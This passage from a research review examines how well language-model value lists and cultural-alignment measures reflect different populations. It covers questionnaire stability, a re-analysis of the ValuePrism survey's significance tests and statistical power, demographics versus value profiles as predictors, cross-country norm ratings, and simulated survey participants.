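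The reasons varied less. Farid and colleagues used a second model to classify the explanations of their best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. Divine command theory, on which an act is right because God commands it, accounted for at most 3 per cent of explanations in any language, including Arabic. This may be less often than human speakers would appeal to God over the same dilemmas, but the study does not report a human comparison.

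### Are the answers stable?

One objection is that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not reflect a leaning at all. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews several findings that support this objection. In one experiment, GPT-4 chose the option in a particular position up to 92 per cent of the time. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 questionnaires that people had also taken. People who agreed with a statement usually disagreed with its opposite (correlations of about −0.7 to −0.8), whereas models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too (0.6 to 0.8).

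Researchers can guard against some of these problems. Haslett and colleagues corrected for models' general tendency to give high ratings, and Agarwal and colleagues changed the order of the options in their opinion questions. But neither step shows that a model would express the same values in a different task.

GYROval tests whether results hold when the task changes. Each of its 224 scenarios offers two defensible options, which contrast either sacred with secular values or obedience with emancipation. Twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered as an adviser, an agent, someone choosing for another person and a judge of someone else's behaviour. They chose the secular or emancipative option 80 per cent of the time when judging others, but 57 per cent when acting as an agent.

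The models' ranking was more stable than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, though some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. Translating the scenarios into Russian changed the scores of 11 models by only about three percentage points on average and left most of the ranking unchanged. Didenko and colleagues conclude that comparing models with each other is safer than interpreting a single score.

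This only partly answers the objection. To say which country a model is closest to, researchers need its actual position, and that position changed with the role. GYROval has no human answers, so it can't place a model near any country. Its main test also never swapped the order of the options. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically, so a model that simply preferred the second option would look secular and emancipative.

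The choice of questions may matter too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) again found models close to WEIRD populations, but attributes this less to the training data than to the method, which relies on ten questions in English. It notes that three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text still landed on the self-expression side of the map. Haslett and colleagues found an American leaning with different questions and with prompts in Chinese, so the ten English questions can't be the whole explanation. Some researchers now use many more questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, puts 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4 and three other models.

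### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

A country's average answer can hide large differences among its people, and the cultural map shows all of India as a single point. A model could match Norway's average and still be far from the values of the Ahmadi Muslims who live there.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that critics call such frameworks reductionist because they treat nations as uniform, but reply that the frameworks are still useful at an early stage of research. Their opinion test partly addresses the criticism because it compares the full spread of answers in each country rather than the average. It would show, for instance, that a model had missed the split among Indians over military rule, but researchers would need to separate the answers by religion, region or caste to learn which Indians held which view.

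Country comparisons can support a broad claim, for example that models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. But Haslett and colleagues warn that the differences they found do not reliably predict any individual's values.

### From leaning to omission

Even a reliable measure of a model's leaning would not show which values the model leaves out when listing them. In a survey, the model rates values, whereas a prompt like ValuePrism's only requires it to name them. A model that gives tradition little weight may still list it, just as a nonbeliever might list obedience to God.

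A leaning could still cause omissions when the list is short. Suppose a model would list a mother's safety first and a duty to God tenth. If the list stops at eight items, as Kaleido's usually does, it omits the duty to God even though the model could have generated it.

Some evidence suggests that models draw on a narrow range of values when they write freely. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* sorted the reasons that people and models gave for their moral judgments into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions but 35.2 per cent of the people's. Part of this gap may arise because a crowd of people naturally gives more varied reasons than a model, and because the study did not ask the models for full lists of reasons.

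Questionnaire answers may not reliably predict which values a model omits. STONIC, a study described by Didenko and colleagues, compared how models ranked Schwartz's values in a questionnaire with the values in their free-text responses to situations. Across 14 models, the median correlation was only 0.04. However, *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (2023) also found a bias towards WEIRD values in free text from earlier models, so the Western leaning is not confined to questionnaires.

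None of these studies measured both a model's leaning and the gaps in its value lists. Researchers could do so by giving several models survey questions, asking the same models for lists of values, and checking whether the models whose answers differ most from a population's also omit more of that population's considerations. A Western leaning makes a short list somewhat more likely to omit a filial or religious duty, but researchers would have to check the list to know whether it does.

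## Do people of different groups agree with the lists?

The simplest way to check a list is to ask people of different backgrounds about it. Sorensen and colleagues did this for ValuePrism in 2023. They recruited 613 people in the United States (612 according to their appendix) through CloudResearch, a survey service that can target demographic groups, and tried to reach marginalised groups in particular. The respondents gave about 31,000 ratings of 683 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed for 100 situations, or about 50 ratings per person and 45 per item. Respondents also reported their age, gender, race, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education.

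### What the respondents answered

Respondents were told to judge each claim by their own subjective values. They saw each claim with GPT-4's explanation and the question "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" On another screen, they saw the whole list for the situation and were asked whether they had any opinions or perspectives on the action that the claims did not represent.

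On average, respondents agreed with 81 per cent of the items and reported a missing perspective 30 per cent of the time. Agreement varied widely between items. Everyone agreed that encouraging people to prevent theft can promote personal responsibility, but only 8 per cent agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord. About a quarter agreed that killing a potato to save a frog could show a lack of respect for nature. Agreement this low probably means that GPT-4 wrote an odd item rather than one that reflects a minority view, since it's hard to think of a group that believes tenants should tip their landlords.

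The wording of the items makes some answers hard to interpret. The potato item begins "Some might argue", and in another, Somali pirates who hold a ship to ransom "perceive" their cause as just. A respondent could agree that the pirates see it that way without sharing that value.

People also had little to disagree about in some situations. One survey screen was about copying brushless drivetrains (a type of electric motor system) without credit, and all six of its items counted against the copying. A religious respondent and an atheist would probably rate such a list similarly, even if they disagreed about family or worship.

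### What the significance tests compared

Sorensen and colleagues analysed each demographic category in two ways. The first was an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several subgroups differ by more than expected from the variation within them. The second was a test for a trend in ordered categories, such as age, or a comparison of the largest subgroup with everyone else in unordered ones, such as religion. Applying both analyses to eight categories and two questions gave 32 tests.

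Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this is below 0.05. The p-values had these ranges:

| Analysis | Agreement | Missing perspective |
|---|---|---|
| All subgroups in a category | 0.194 to 0.995 | 0.132 to 0.889 |
| Trend, or largest subgroup against the rest | 0.107 to 0.995 | 0.021 to 0.972 |

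Only two of the 32 tests gave a p-value below 0.05. Men were more likely than other respondents to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely to do so than others (p = 0.029). But 32 tests would produce between one and two such results on average even if no groups differed. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Neither result met the new threshold of about 0.0016.

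The correction was reasonable, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. Sorensen and colleagues were careful to say only that they did not reject the hypothesis that the groups were the same. This is not evidence that the groups were the same, because a study can also fail to find a difference when it has too few people or compares the wrong quantities.

The sample included too few people from religious minorities to show much about their views. There were 228 Christians, 98 agnostics and 77 atheists, but only 7 Buddhists, 7 Jews, 3 Hindus and 2 Muslims. The two Muslims agreed with 90 per cent of their items, but two people provide almost no evidence about Muslims in general. The comparison of Christians with everyone else grouped the Muslims with the atheists. The published breakdowns also cover only 468 people, and the breakdown by race covers 412.

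### How large a gap could have gone unnoticed

The published tables give a standard error for each subgroup, which measures how far its average might be from the true figure by chance. Readers can use these errors to calculate how large a gap between two groups must be to be statistically significant. The figures below are calculated from the tables, and Sorensen and colleagues did not report them.

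The 168 white respondents agreed with 80.5 per cent of items (standard error 3.1 points), and the 34 Hispanic respondents with 76.8 per cent (7.4 points). The error of the gap between them combines the two:

√(3.1² + 7.4²) = 8.0 points

The observed agreement rate was 3.7 points lower for Hispanic people than for white people, but a gap would have to be about 16 points (1.96 times its standard error) to be significant at the usual level. By these figures, the true rate for Hispanic people could be anywhere from 19 points lower to 12 points higher. Even a true gap of 16 points would be significant only about half the time, and the gap would have to be about 22 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

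These errors are probably too large, however. They almost exactly match the formula for a survey in which each person answers a single yes-or-no question:

error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1))

Here p is the agreement rate and n is the number of people. For white respondents, the formula gives √(0.805 × 0.195 ÷ 167), or 3.1 points, which matches the published figure. For Hispanic respondents, it gives just under 7.4 points. But each person gave about 50 ratings, which give a more precise estimate of that person's agreement rate than a single rating would.

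How much more they reveal depends on how similar each person's answers are. This is measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if knowing one of a person's answers doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if each person always gives the same answer. The study doesn't report this correlation, so the middle row below uses an assumed value.

| Correlation between one person's answers | Smallest significant gap between white and Hispanic respondents |
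|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 5 points |
| 1 | about 16 points |

The published errors correspond to the last row, which can't be right because hardly anyone would agree with all 50 items or reject all 50. The first row is too optimistic because some people agree more readily than others. The situations each person happened to receive also matter.

The study could probably detect gaps of less than 16 points, because its tests evidently used smaller errors than the tables show. Men reported a missing perspective 33.8 per cent of the time and other respondents about 27.5 per cent. With the published errors, this gap would have a p-value of about 0.14, but the researchers report 0.021. The tables don't show how small a gap the study could detect.

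A better study would need many more people from minority groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a five-point gap in agreement between two groups, it would need about 115 people in each if the correlation were 0.1, and about 965 in each if the published errors were right. Sorensen and colleagues had 115 Black respondents but only 61 Asian and 34 Hispanic ones, and wrote that they hoped to run a larger survey.

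### Equal averages can hide different objections

The tests have a second problem, which more respondents would not fix. They compared each group's average agreement over all its items, and two groups can have the same average while rejecting different things. The table below shows an invented example based on the care-home decision.

| Consideration | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's safety | agrees | agrees |
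| The mother's right to decide where she lives | agrees | agrees |
| Duty to see that she is well looked after | agrees | agrees |
| The caregiver's own well-being | agrees | rejects |
| Duty to obey God by caring for her | rejects | agrees |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |

These groups disagree completely about two of the five items, but a test of their averages would find no difference, even with a million people in each group.

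Suppose that group B makes up a tenth of the sample, and a developer drops the item with the lowest overall agreement. Ninety per cent of the sample accepts the caregiver's well-being and 10 per cent accepts the duty to God, so the developer drops the duty to God. Group A then agrees with everything on the list, and group B's agreement falls to 75 per cent. A developer who relied on the original averages would not have expected the change to affect the groups differently.

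To find such disagreements, researchers have to compare the groups item by item. This survey collected only about 45 ratings per item across all the subgroups, so its data allow only a rough comparison.

### Items that split liberals and conservatives

Sorensen and colleagues did look at individual items for one category, political orientation. They list six on which liberals and conservatives diverged most:

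| Situation | Consideration | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing rich people's land to the poor | Efficiency (land may be better used) | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Sheltering or feeding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | Duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
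| Hugging someone | Social norms | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |
| Scolding one's saintly father at a wedding | Emotional expression | 23 of 29 | 6 of 6 |

Several of these splits make political sense. For instance, conservatives might well be more likely to agree that people should earn what they receive. The splits also show how the averaging problem can arise. Over the whole survey, agreement was 82 per cent among self-described liberals and 80 per cent among self-described conservatives. Liberals agreed more with some items and conservatives with others, so the differences could partly cancel out.

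But the samples are very small. Only three conservatives rated the item about land, and if one of the six who rated the wedding item had disagreed, the gap would have shrunk from 21 points to 4. The researchers also picked these items because they were the most extreme of 683. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives the fugitive item a p-value of about 0.002. Among 683 items, chance alone could produce one or two splits as large, so this is weaker evidence than it would be for an item chosen in advance. The table is therefore better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence that liberals and conservatives differ on these points.

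### What people reported missing

Sorensen and colleagues mention the 30 per cent missing-perspective rate only in their appendix, although it is more relevant to coverage than the agreement rate. When they discuss the risk that the data reflects majority values, they instead cite the earlier quality check and say that less than 1 per cent of situations were lacking.

The two figures differ so much mainly because the quality check, where the rate was 0.35 per cent, only offered an optional box, whereas the later survey asked every respondent directly about their own views. The survey also used the broader words "opinions or perspectives", so a judgement about the action could count as a missing perspective.

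The researchers read the answers by hand and treated replies such as "nothing I can think of" as reporting no gap. But many of the replies they counted as gaps said only "Yes", and others were too general to use, such as "do what is correct". One person wrote "Take care of orphan is not wrong", which is a judgment rather than a further value. Sorensen and colleagues take such replies as a sign that some perspectives don't fit into values, rights and duties. They don't say how many answers named something specific, so the share of lists with an identifiable gap could be well below 30 per cent. However, the figure would also leave out anyone who held a missing view but didn't want to type it out.

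The most striking difference between subgroups is between bisexual and straight respondents. The 35 bisexual respondents reported a missing perspective 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 390 straight respondents. This 27-point gap has a p-value of about 0.002, based on the published errors.

However, a reader who notices this gap has already looked through 61 subgroups. Comparing each with the largest in its category would take 53 tests, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.0009. The same tables contain other unexpectedly high and low figures, such as 57.5 per cent for the 14 people aged 65 or older and 16.9 per cent for the 39 people with an associate degree. Among this many subgroups, some small ones will have extreme averages by chance, and it's easy to think of an explanation afterwards.

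The difference between straight and non-straight respondents comes entirely from the bisexual group, so it doesn't show that the lists neglect the views of sexual minorities in general. The rate was 15.9 per cent among the 10 lesbian respondents, 27.5 per cent among the 5 gay respondents and 26.6 per cent among the 15 pansexual respondents. People who were neither straight nor bisexual, or who preferred not to say, had a combined rate of about 27 per cent, slightly below that of straight people. The bisexual figure may still reflect a real gap in the lists, but to find out, researchers would have to state the prediction in advance and test it on new respondents.

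### How well demographics predict judgments

More recent studies instead measure how much a person's demographics help predict their judgments. If demographics help very little, group averages should be close even in a large, well-designed survey.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Differences between groups therefore could not come from seeing different requests. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the requests explained 27 per cent. Race, sexual orientation and the importance of religion were not significant predictors on their own.

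A minority of raters can still differ from the rest even when group membership explains little of the variation in ratings. Suppose a tenth of the raters consistently gave scores ten points higher than everyone else, and the standard deviation of all the ratings was 30 points. Membership of that group would explain only 1 per cent of the variation (0.1 × 0.9 × 10² ÷ 30²). The study also had only 100 raters, so any small group contained few people.

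Li and colleagues found some differences that would not show up in an overall average. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed how strongly a risk of harm to children raised a person's rating. These effects were small, but they resemble the invented care-home case, where the groups differ on particular subjects rather than in how readily they agree overall.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model could learn how people's demographics relate to their judgments. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings it had seen in training, but made almost no difference for new people.

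This appears to be because the model used the demographic details to recognise individuals. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, those details identify her, and the model can learn how she rates without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. Consistent with this, the model predicted known raters' answers better from an identification number than from demographic details, and adding the details to the number helped little. However, the study didn't include religion or politics, and judging whether an email is polite is quite different from judging whether one owes a parent care.

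### Value profiles

If demographics predict so little, a description of a person's values might do better. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests this. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short list in plain English of values that could explain them. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from the profile alone. The paper compares the second model's accuracy with that of models given the person's demographics, the ratings used to write the profile, or no information about the person.

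| Information about the rater | US opinion survey | Hate speech | Toxic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| All demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Earlier ratings | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

Demographic information clearly improved accuracy only in the opinion survey, where political ideology alone raised it to 59.2 per cent. In the hate-speech data, the most useful demographic question, about the importance of religion, added less than one point.

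The comparison favours the profiles in one respect. A profile comes from the person's own ratings on the same task, while demographics come from outside it. One profile for the toxicity data begins with "High tolerance for offensive language", which is close to a summary of how the person had rated other conversations. The study therefore shows that a few of someone's judgments reveal more about their next judgment than their demographics do. It doesn't show that broad moral values explain both. (The researchers also ran the method on ValuePrism, but treated each value, right or duty as if it were a rater, so those results don't reveal how the people in the 2023 survey differed.)

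The same study grouped raters by their profiles. In the opinion survey, the groups largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives. In the toxicity data, they cut across every demographic category, so sorting people by race or age would have missed the main disagreement. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, calls such groups "far more predictive" than demographic groups of the same size. The toxicity ratings support this description, since two profile groups gave 75.6 per cent accuracy and grouping by country gave 71.6. The description overstates the result for the opinion survey, where four profile groups gave 60.1 per cent, less than one point better than grouping by ideology.

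Evidence from broader moral questions is mixed. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, had GPT-4o predict people's answers to questions in the World Values Survey. With the answers reduced to broad options, such as satisfied or dissatisfied, GPT-4o was right 54.8 per cent of the time with no information about the person, 60.3 per cent with demographics and 63.5 per cent with 200 statements of the person's values. With more finely graded answers, GPT-4o did better with demographics (40.7 per cent) than with the value statements (35.6 per cent).

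GPT-4o used neither value statements nor demographic information well. Choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 65.0 per cent of the time for the broad options and 48.7 per cent for the finer ones. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on survey answers reached 74.7 and 60.6 per cent using value statements. The statements therefore contained useful information that GPT-4o did not use, and its scores are a poor guide to how much values or demographics matter.

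*ExpertIVS* (2026) suggests that values and demographics are only loosely linked. It had language models work out people's demographics from written accounts of their values. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5 per cent for Kenya to 59.2 per cent for the United Kingdom, and country was the easiest attribute to work out. Adding demographics to these accounts made little difference to the models' predictions of people's answers, though it helped where the accounts contained no direct evidence.

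A person's values may also affect which values they notice in a text. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people labelled the values expressed in social media posts. For 8 of 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were either more likely or less likely than others to see it in a post, which may mean that they projected their own values onto it. Age made a detectable difference for only one value. If something similar happens with value lists, an annotator could read her own view into a vague entry and report nothing missing. However, the eight were values such as achievement, stimulation and security, so the result may not extend to religious duties.

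These findings favour asking participants in a survey of value lists directly what they value, as well as recording their demographics. To learn how the lists look to people who feel answerable to God for their parents' care, researchers could recruit people who say they feel that way, whatever their religion or race. A profile inferred from ratings would not be enough to find them, because if none of the rated items involves a duty to God, two people who differ only on that point will give the same ratings.

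## How people from several countries judge generated norms and values

Everyone who rated the ValuePrism lists in the 2023 survey was in the United States. Other researchers have asked people from several countries to judge what models write, though usually single norms or verdicts rather than whole lists. People in very different places accept much of this output, partly because it is so general.

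### Verdicts from volunteers around the world

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked 612 unpaid volunteers how acceptable they found 300 short situations, such as telling a woman what to do. The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The researchers took the situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday norms labelled mainly by white, college-educated American women, and favoured controversial ones. They averaged each demographic group's ratings of each situation, then correlated these averages with Social Chemistry's labels, GPT-4's verdicts and those of Delphi, the model whose demo supplied ValuePrism's situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's ratings rose and fell exactly with the labels or verdicts.

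| Where the volunteers had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
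| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Social Chemistry also matched college-educated people (0.74), people in their twenties (0.74) and white people (0.73) better than people of other education levels, ages and ethnicities. Santy and colleagues conclude from this and a similar test on hate speech that datasets and models align mainly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The table fits that conclusion only loosely. Delphi matched people from the Baltic countries best, and GPT-4 matched volunteers from Confucian countries as well as it matched English speakers, and better than it matched Protestant Europeans.

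The number of ratings also affects the order. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation, while Latin America supplied fewer than one. A single person's rating is a noisy guide to a group's view, and noise lowers a correlation even if the group's real views match perfectly well. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much. If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, which is close to the level of agreement among the English-speaking volunteers, the average of *k* ratings has this reliability:

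reliability = 0.5k ÷ (1 + 0.5(k − 1))

The correlation shrinks by the square root of this figure. If a group's true views had a correlation of 0.78 with Social Chemistry, the study would find about 0.77 with 28 ratings per situation, but only about 0.55 with one. It found roughly 0.55 for African-Islamic countries, so their low score may be weak evidence of their views. Sample size makes the lowest rows hard to interpret, but it can't explain the whole order, since Confucian countries scored 0.75 with fewer than two ratings per situation.

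A model could match people's verdicts perfectly without considering their reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people in Singapore who answered a question about a request to keep air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Both said that compliance should be a personal choice and that neighbours should not apply pressure, but one gave priority to educating people with facts and using resources wisely, and the other to people's freedom to choose how they live.

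### Rules of thumb from film plots

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, had people and a model write the norms. They took plots from English Wikipedia for 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three people from the film's country read each plot and wrote three to five rules of thumb that they thought their culture would accept. The researchers asked GPT-4o for five rules per plot without naming a culture, and for five more written as someone with that country's cultural background.

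Other people from the same countries then rated the rules, usually five to a rule. They scored from 1 to 5 how accurately each rule described a norm in their country and how specific it was to that country, and said whether it reinforced a stereotype. 88 people wrote rules and 56 rated them. Participants had to have lived in the country for at least five of the past 15 years, but those from China, India and Iran now lived in English-speaking countries. Before participants started, the researchers showed them pictures of things such as the country's flag, landmarks and festivals, and asked questions about the pictures to bring its culture to mind.

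GPT-4o's rules scored at least 3.8 for accuracy in every country. They did as well as the human rules in India and Iran. The gaps were small in China, where GPT-4o's rules scored 0.2 points lower, and in the United States, where they scored 0.1 points higher. The difference in China was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues call the US difference non-significant, although they report a p-value of 0.003 for it.

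However, the model's rules were less culturally specific than the human rules, scoring 0.17 points lower in the researchers' analysis (p = 0.037). Naming the country in the prompt did not significantly change accuracy or specificity, perhaps because names and customs in the plot already revealed the country. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's accuracy comes partly from choosing norms that people in any culture can accept.

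This is a modest difference on a five-point scale, and the p-value is not far below 0.05. The instructions may also have contributed. The human writers were asked for rules that fit established norms in their country, while the model was asked to explain the basics of right and wrong to a computer, as if to a five-year-old, with "It is rude to curse at people" as an example. The model's prompt also included a warning against overly generic statements, but a request for the basics is likely to produce general rules.

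The human rules were not very specific either. Average specificity ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 for both people and the model, where 1 means that a norm is common to many cultures. Much of what people find relevant in a story about their own country is therefore widely shared, and a list can reasonably include such norms. The ratings can't show which human rules the model missed, because Liu and colleagues had people judge each rule separately and did not match the two sets for each film. The study therefore gives no figure for coverage.

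### When an accurate norm counts as a stereotype

Raters were also more likely to consider a rule a stereotype if it came from a person than if it came from GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may feel freer to generalise about their own group, that safety training may make the model avoid anything that could offend, or that the model may have learned less about each culture, including its stereotypes.

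Raters called specific rules stereotypes more often than general ones, with a correlation of 0.46. All five raters of the Chinese rule "It is honorable to fulfill family obligations" called it a stereotype, though four gave it full marks for accuracy and the other gave it 3. All five Indian raters also called "It is traditional to get an arranged marriage" a stereotype, and all five gave it full marks for accuracy.

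These answers are compatible, because a rule can describe a real norm and still be a stereotype when someone assumes that every Chinese or Indian person follows it. Removing whatever raters call stereotypical from a value list can therefore remove accurate norms too. In the care-home case, such a filter could remove filial duty as a cliché about Asian families, even though the families concerned would call it accurate.

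### Predicting what other people would accept

Liu and colleagues then sampled 20 rules from each country and asked GPT-4o to estimate how accurate people would find each one, first with no country named and then for people from each of the four countries. They collected 30 answers per rule and condition and compared the distributions of ratings using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ more. The ratings with no country named were closest to those GPT-4o predicted for Americans (0.12), followed by Iranians (0.20), Indians (0.24) and Chinese people (0.33).

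This fits the American leaning that survey comparisons have found. But the test compares GPT-4o's default answers with its own portrayal of each nationality, not with answers from real people, and that portrayal may be wrong.

In some cases, GPT-4o's predictions clearly reflected stereotypes. The researchers collected 338 rules that raters had found highly stereotypical, along with a few whose opposites are stereotypes, and had GPT-4o predict the ratings again. Chinese raters moderately agreed with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time." GPT-4o rated it highly when no country was named, but predicted that Chinese people would most probably disagree. It also predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are not encouraged to live alone, while the Iranian raters were divided. It correctly predicted that Indians would agree with a rule about marrying within one's own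 religion, but Indian raters had judged that rule highly stereotypical.

A model that avoids stereotypes when it writes norms may still rely on them when it predicts what people of a given nationality think. Liu and colleagues discuss only four rules in detail and give no overall rate of stereotyped predictions, so it's unclear how often this happens. This matters for value lists because developers might check a list by asking a model whether people in Iran or China would accept it. The model could reject a value that people there hold, or approve one because it fits a stereotype.

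Several features of the study limit how far its results generalize. Western editors may have written some of the Wikipedia plots, and films tend to show unusual events. Emigrants may see their country's norms differently from people who stayed. The groups of raters were small, with seven for India and ten for Iran. The study tested only one model, GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced.

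### Asking people for their own priorities

Yao and colleagues avoided some of these problems. For their dataset, Re³Culture, they recruited people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore through local annotation companies. They screened participants for nationality, residence, language and cultural identity, and aimed for a mix of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. They describe the sample as "700+" people, but their detailed statistics count 924 who completed the value questionnaires. The averages per person imply that only about 500 of these went on to the main task.

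In that task, each participant chose a topic, such as respect for elders, and wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture are expected to think or act. They then picked a question that they considered culturally important, distinctive and realistic. They selected the values that were relevant to it, ranked them and wrote an answer. The dataset contains 21,631 principles and 6,402 answered questions.

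Participants ranked values twice, once for what their community expects and once for themselves. This removes the ambiguity in the ValuePrism survey's question about missing perspectives. The two sets of values were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues point out that people's ideas of what their community expects may favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what its members value.

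The communities also differed in which situations they thought revealed their values. Chinese participants chose questions about family 1.3 percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Singaporeans chose questions about politics and public affairs 2.1 points more often. These differences are small, but they were often larger within a topic. For example, the four groups chose questions about arts and traditions at similar rates but picked different subjects within that topic. A developer who uses the same situations for every country may therefore miss some that would reveal a particular community's values.

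However, language models wrote the values that participants in Re³Culture chose from, so it is not a fully independent record of what people value. Yao and colleagues had models answer questions both by default and while playing members of 22 cultures. They sorted 544,447 of the resulting value statements into 396 values, the most common of which was "maintaining social harmony and stability". Participants saw up to 12 of these values with each question. When a question had more than 12 candidates, the researchers reserved up to three places for values that models had named while playing someone from the participant's country. They filled the rest by favouring values that many simulated cultures and models had named and avoiding close duplicates, a procedure that tends to select general values.

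Participants could add missing values, but people who are given a list may not think of many others. Reviewers also checked the answers given on behalf of a community and sent back any they thought clearly inaccurate, stereotypical or typical of only a very small minority. They did not apply this rule to personal answers, so those are better for finding unusual views.

### From general values to particular situations

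Yao and colleagues used the questionnaires to test whether people's general values predict their priorities in a particular case. For example, does someone whose questionnaire ranks tradition above self-direction also put tradition first when a question about a wedding involves both? The questionnaire predicted the order of such pairs correctly about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better than the questionnaires of people with very different values, so it contained some information about the person, but not much.

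Priorities change with the subject. Averaged over the four countries, conformity carried more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but self-direction carried three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.36 against 0.12).

The method probably understates the connection. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each value a participant chose to one of Schwartz's ten basic values, although a value like "respecting people's privacy and boundaries" could belong to more than one. Participants also ranked fewer than three values per question on average, which left few pairs to compare. Still, the result resembles STONIC's finding that language models' questionnaire answers hardly predicted the values in their free-text responses. A survey may show that people in a country care about tradition, but researchers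 would still have to ask them whether tradition matters when a parent moves into a care home.

### Simulated people are too alike

Recruiting hundreds of people in each country is expensive, so developers often use models to simulate participants. Yao and colleagues compared such simulations with their human data. They tested recent general models (including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), models built for Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, and models they had trained on cultural data. Telling a model which culture or person to play generally brought its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire closer to the human answers. But the answers of random subsets of the real participants were closer still, and the improvement did not consistently extend to the questions about particular situations.

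When models played people with different demographic profiles, their answers also varied less from group to group than real participants' answers did. Among the real participants, demographic groups within a country differed by an average of 0.306 points on the six-point scale of Schwartz's questionnaire, only slightly less than the average difference of 0.354 between countries. Some of the variation within countries is probably noise, since averages from small groups are less reliable.

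The remaining variety was uneven. The simulated answers tended to be closer to those of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture tested, they were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants themselves valued. A list about care homes with the same biases would favour a country's public image of family duty over the opinions of people old enough to be choosing a home for a parent or themselves.

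### Why generic items win agreement and lose coverage

A general statement always has at least as much support as a more specific one that implies it. For example, anyone who thinks that an elderly mother should live with one of her children must also think that somebody should look after her. The invented figures below show what follows for three communities.

| Consideration | Community A | Community B | Community C | Average agreement |
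|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone should look after ageing parents | 98% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Children should pay for good professional care | 30% | 70% | 40% | 47% |
| Ageing parents should live with one of their children | 85% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| The eldest son and his wife should take the parents in | 60% | 5% | 2% | 22% |

A developer who ranks these items by average agreement will put the first one, which is the least informative, at the top. Agreement with it varies by only three points between communities, compared with 75 points for the statement about living with one's children. It also doesn't help with the decision, because people can cite it for or against a care home, whereas the second statement supports the move and the last two count against it.

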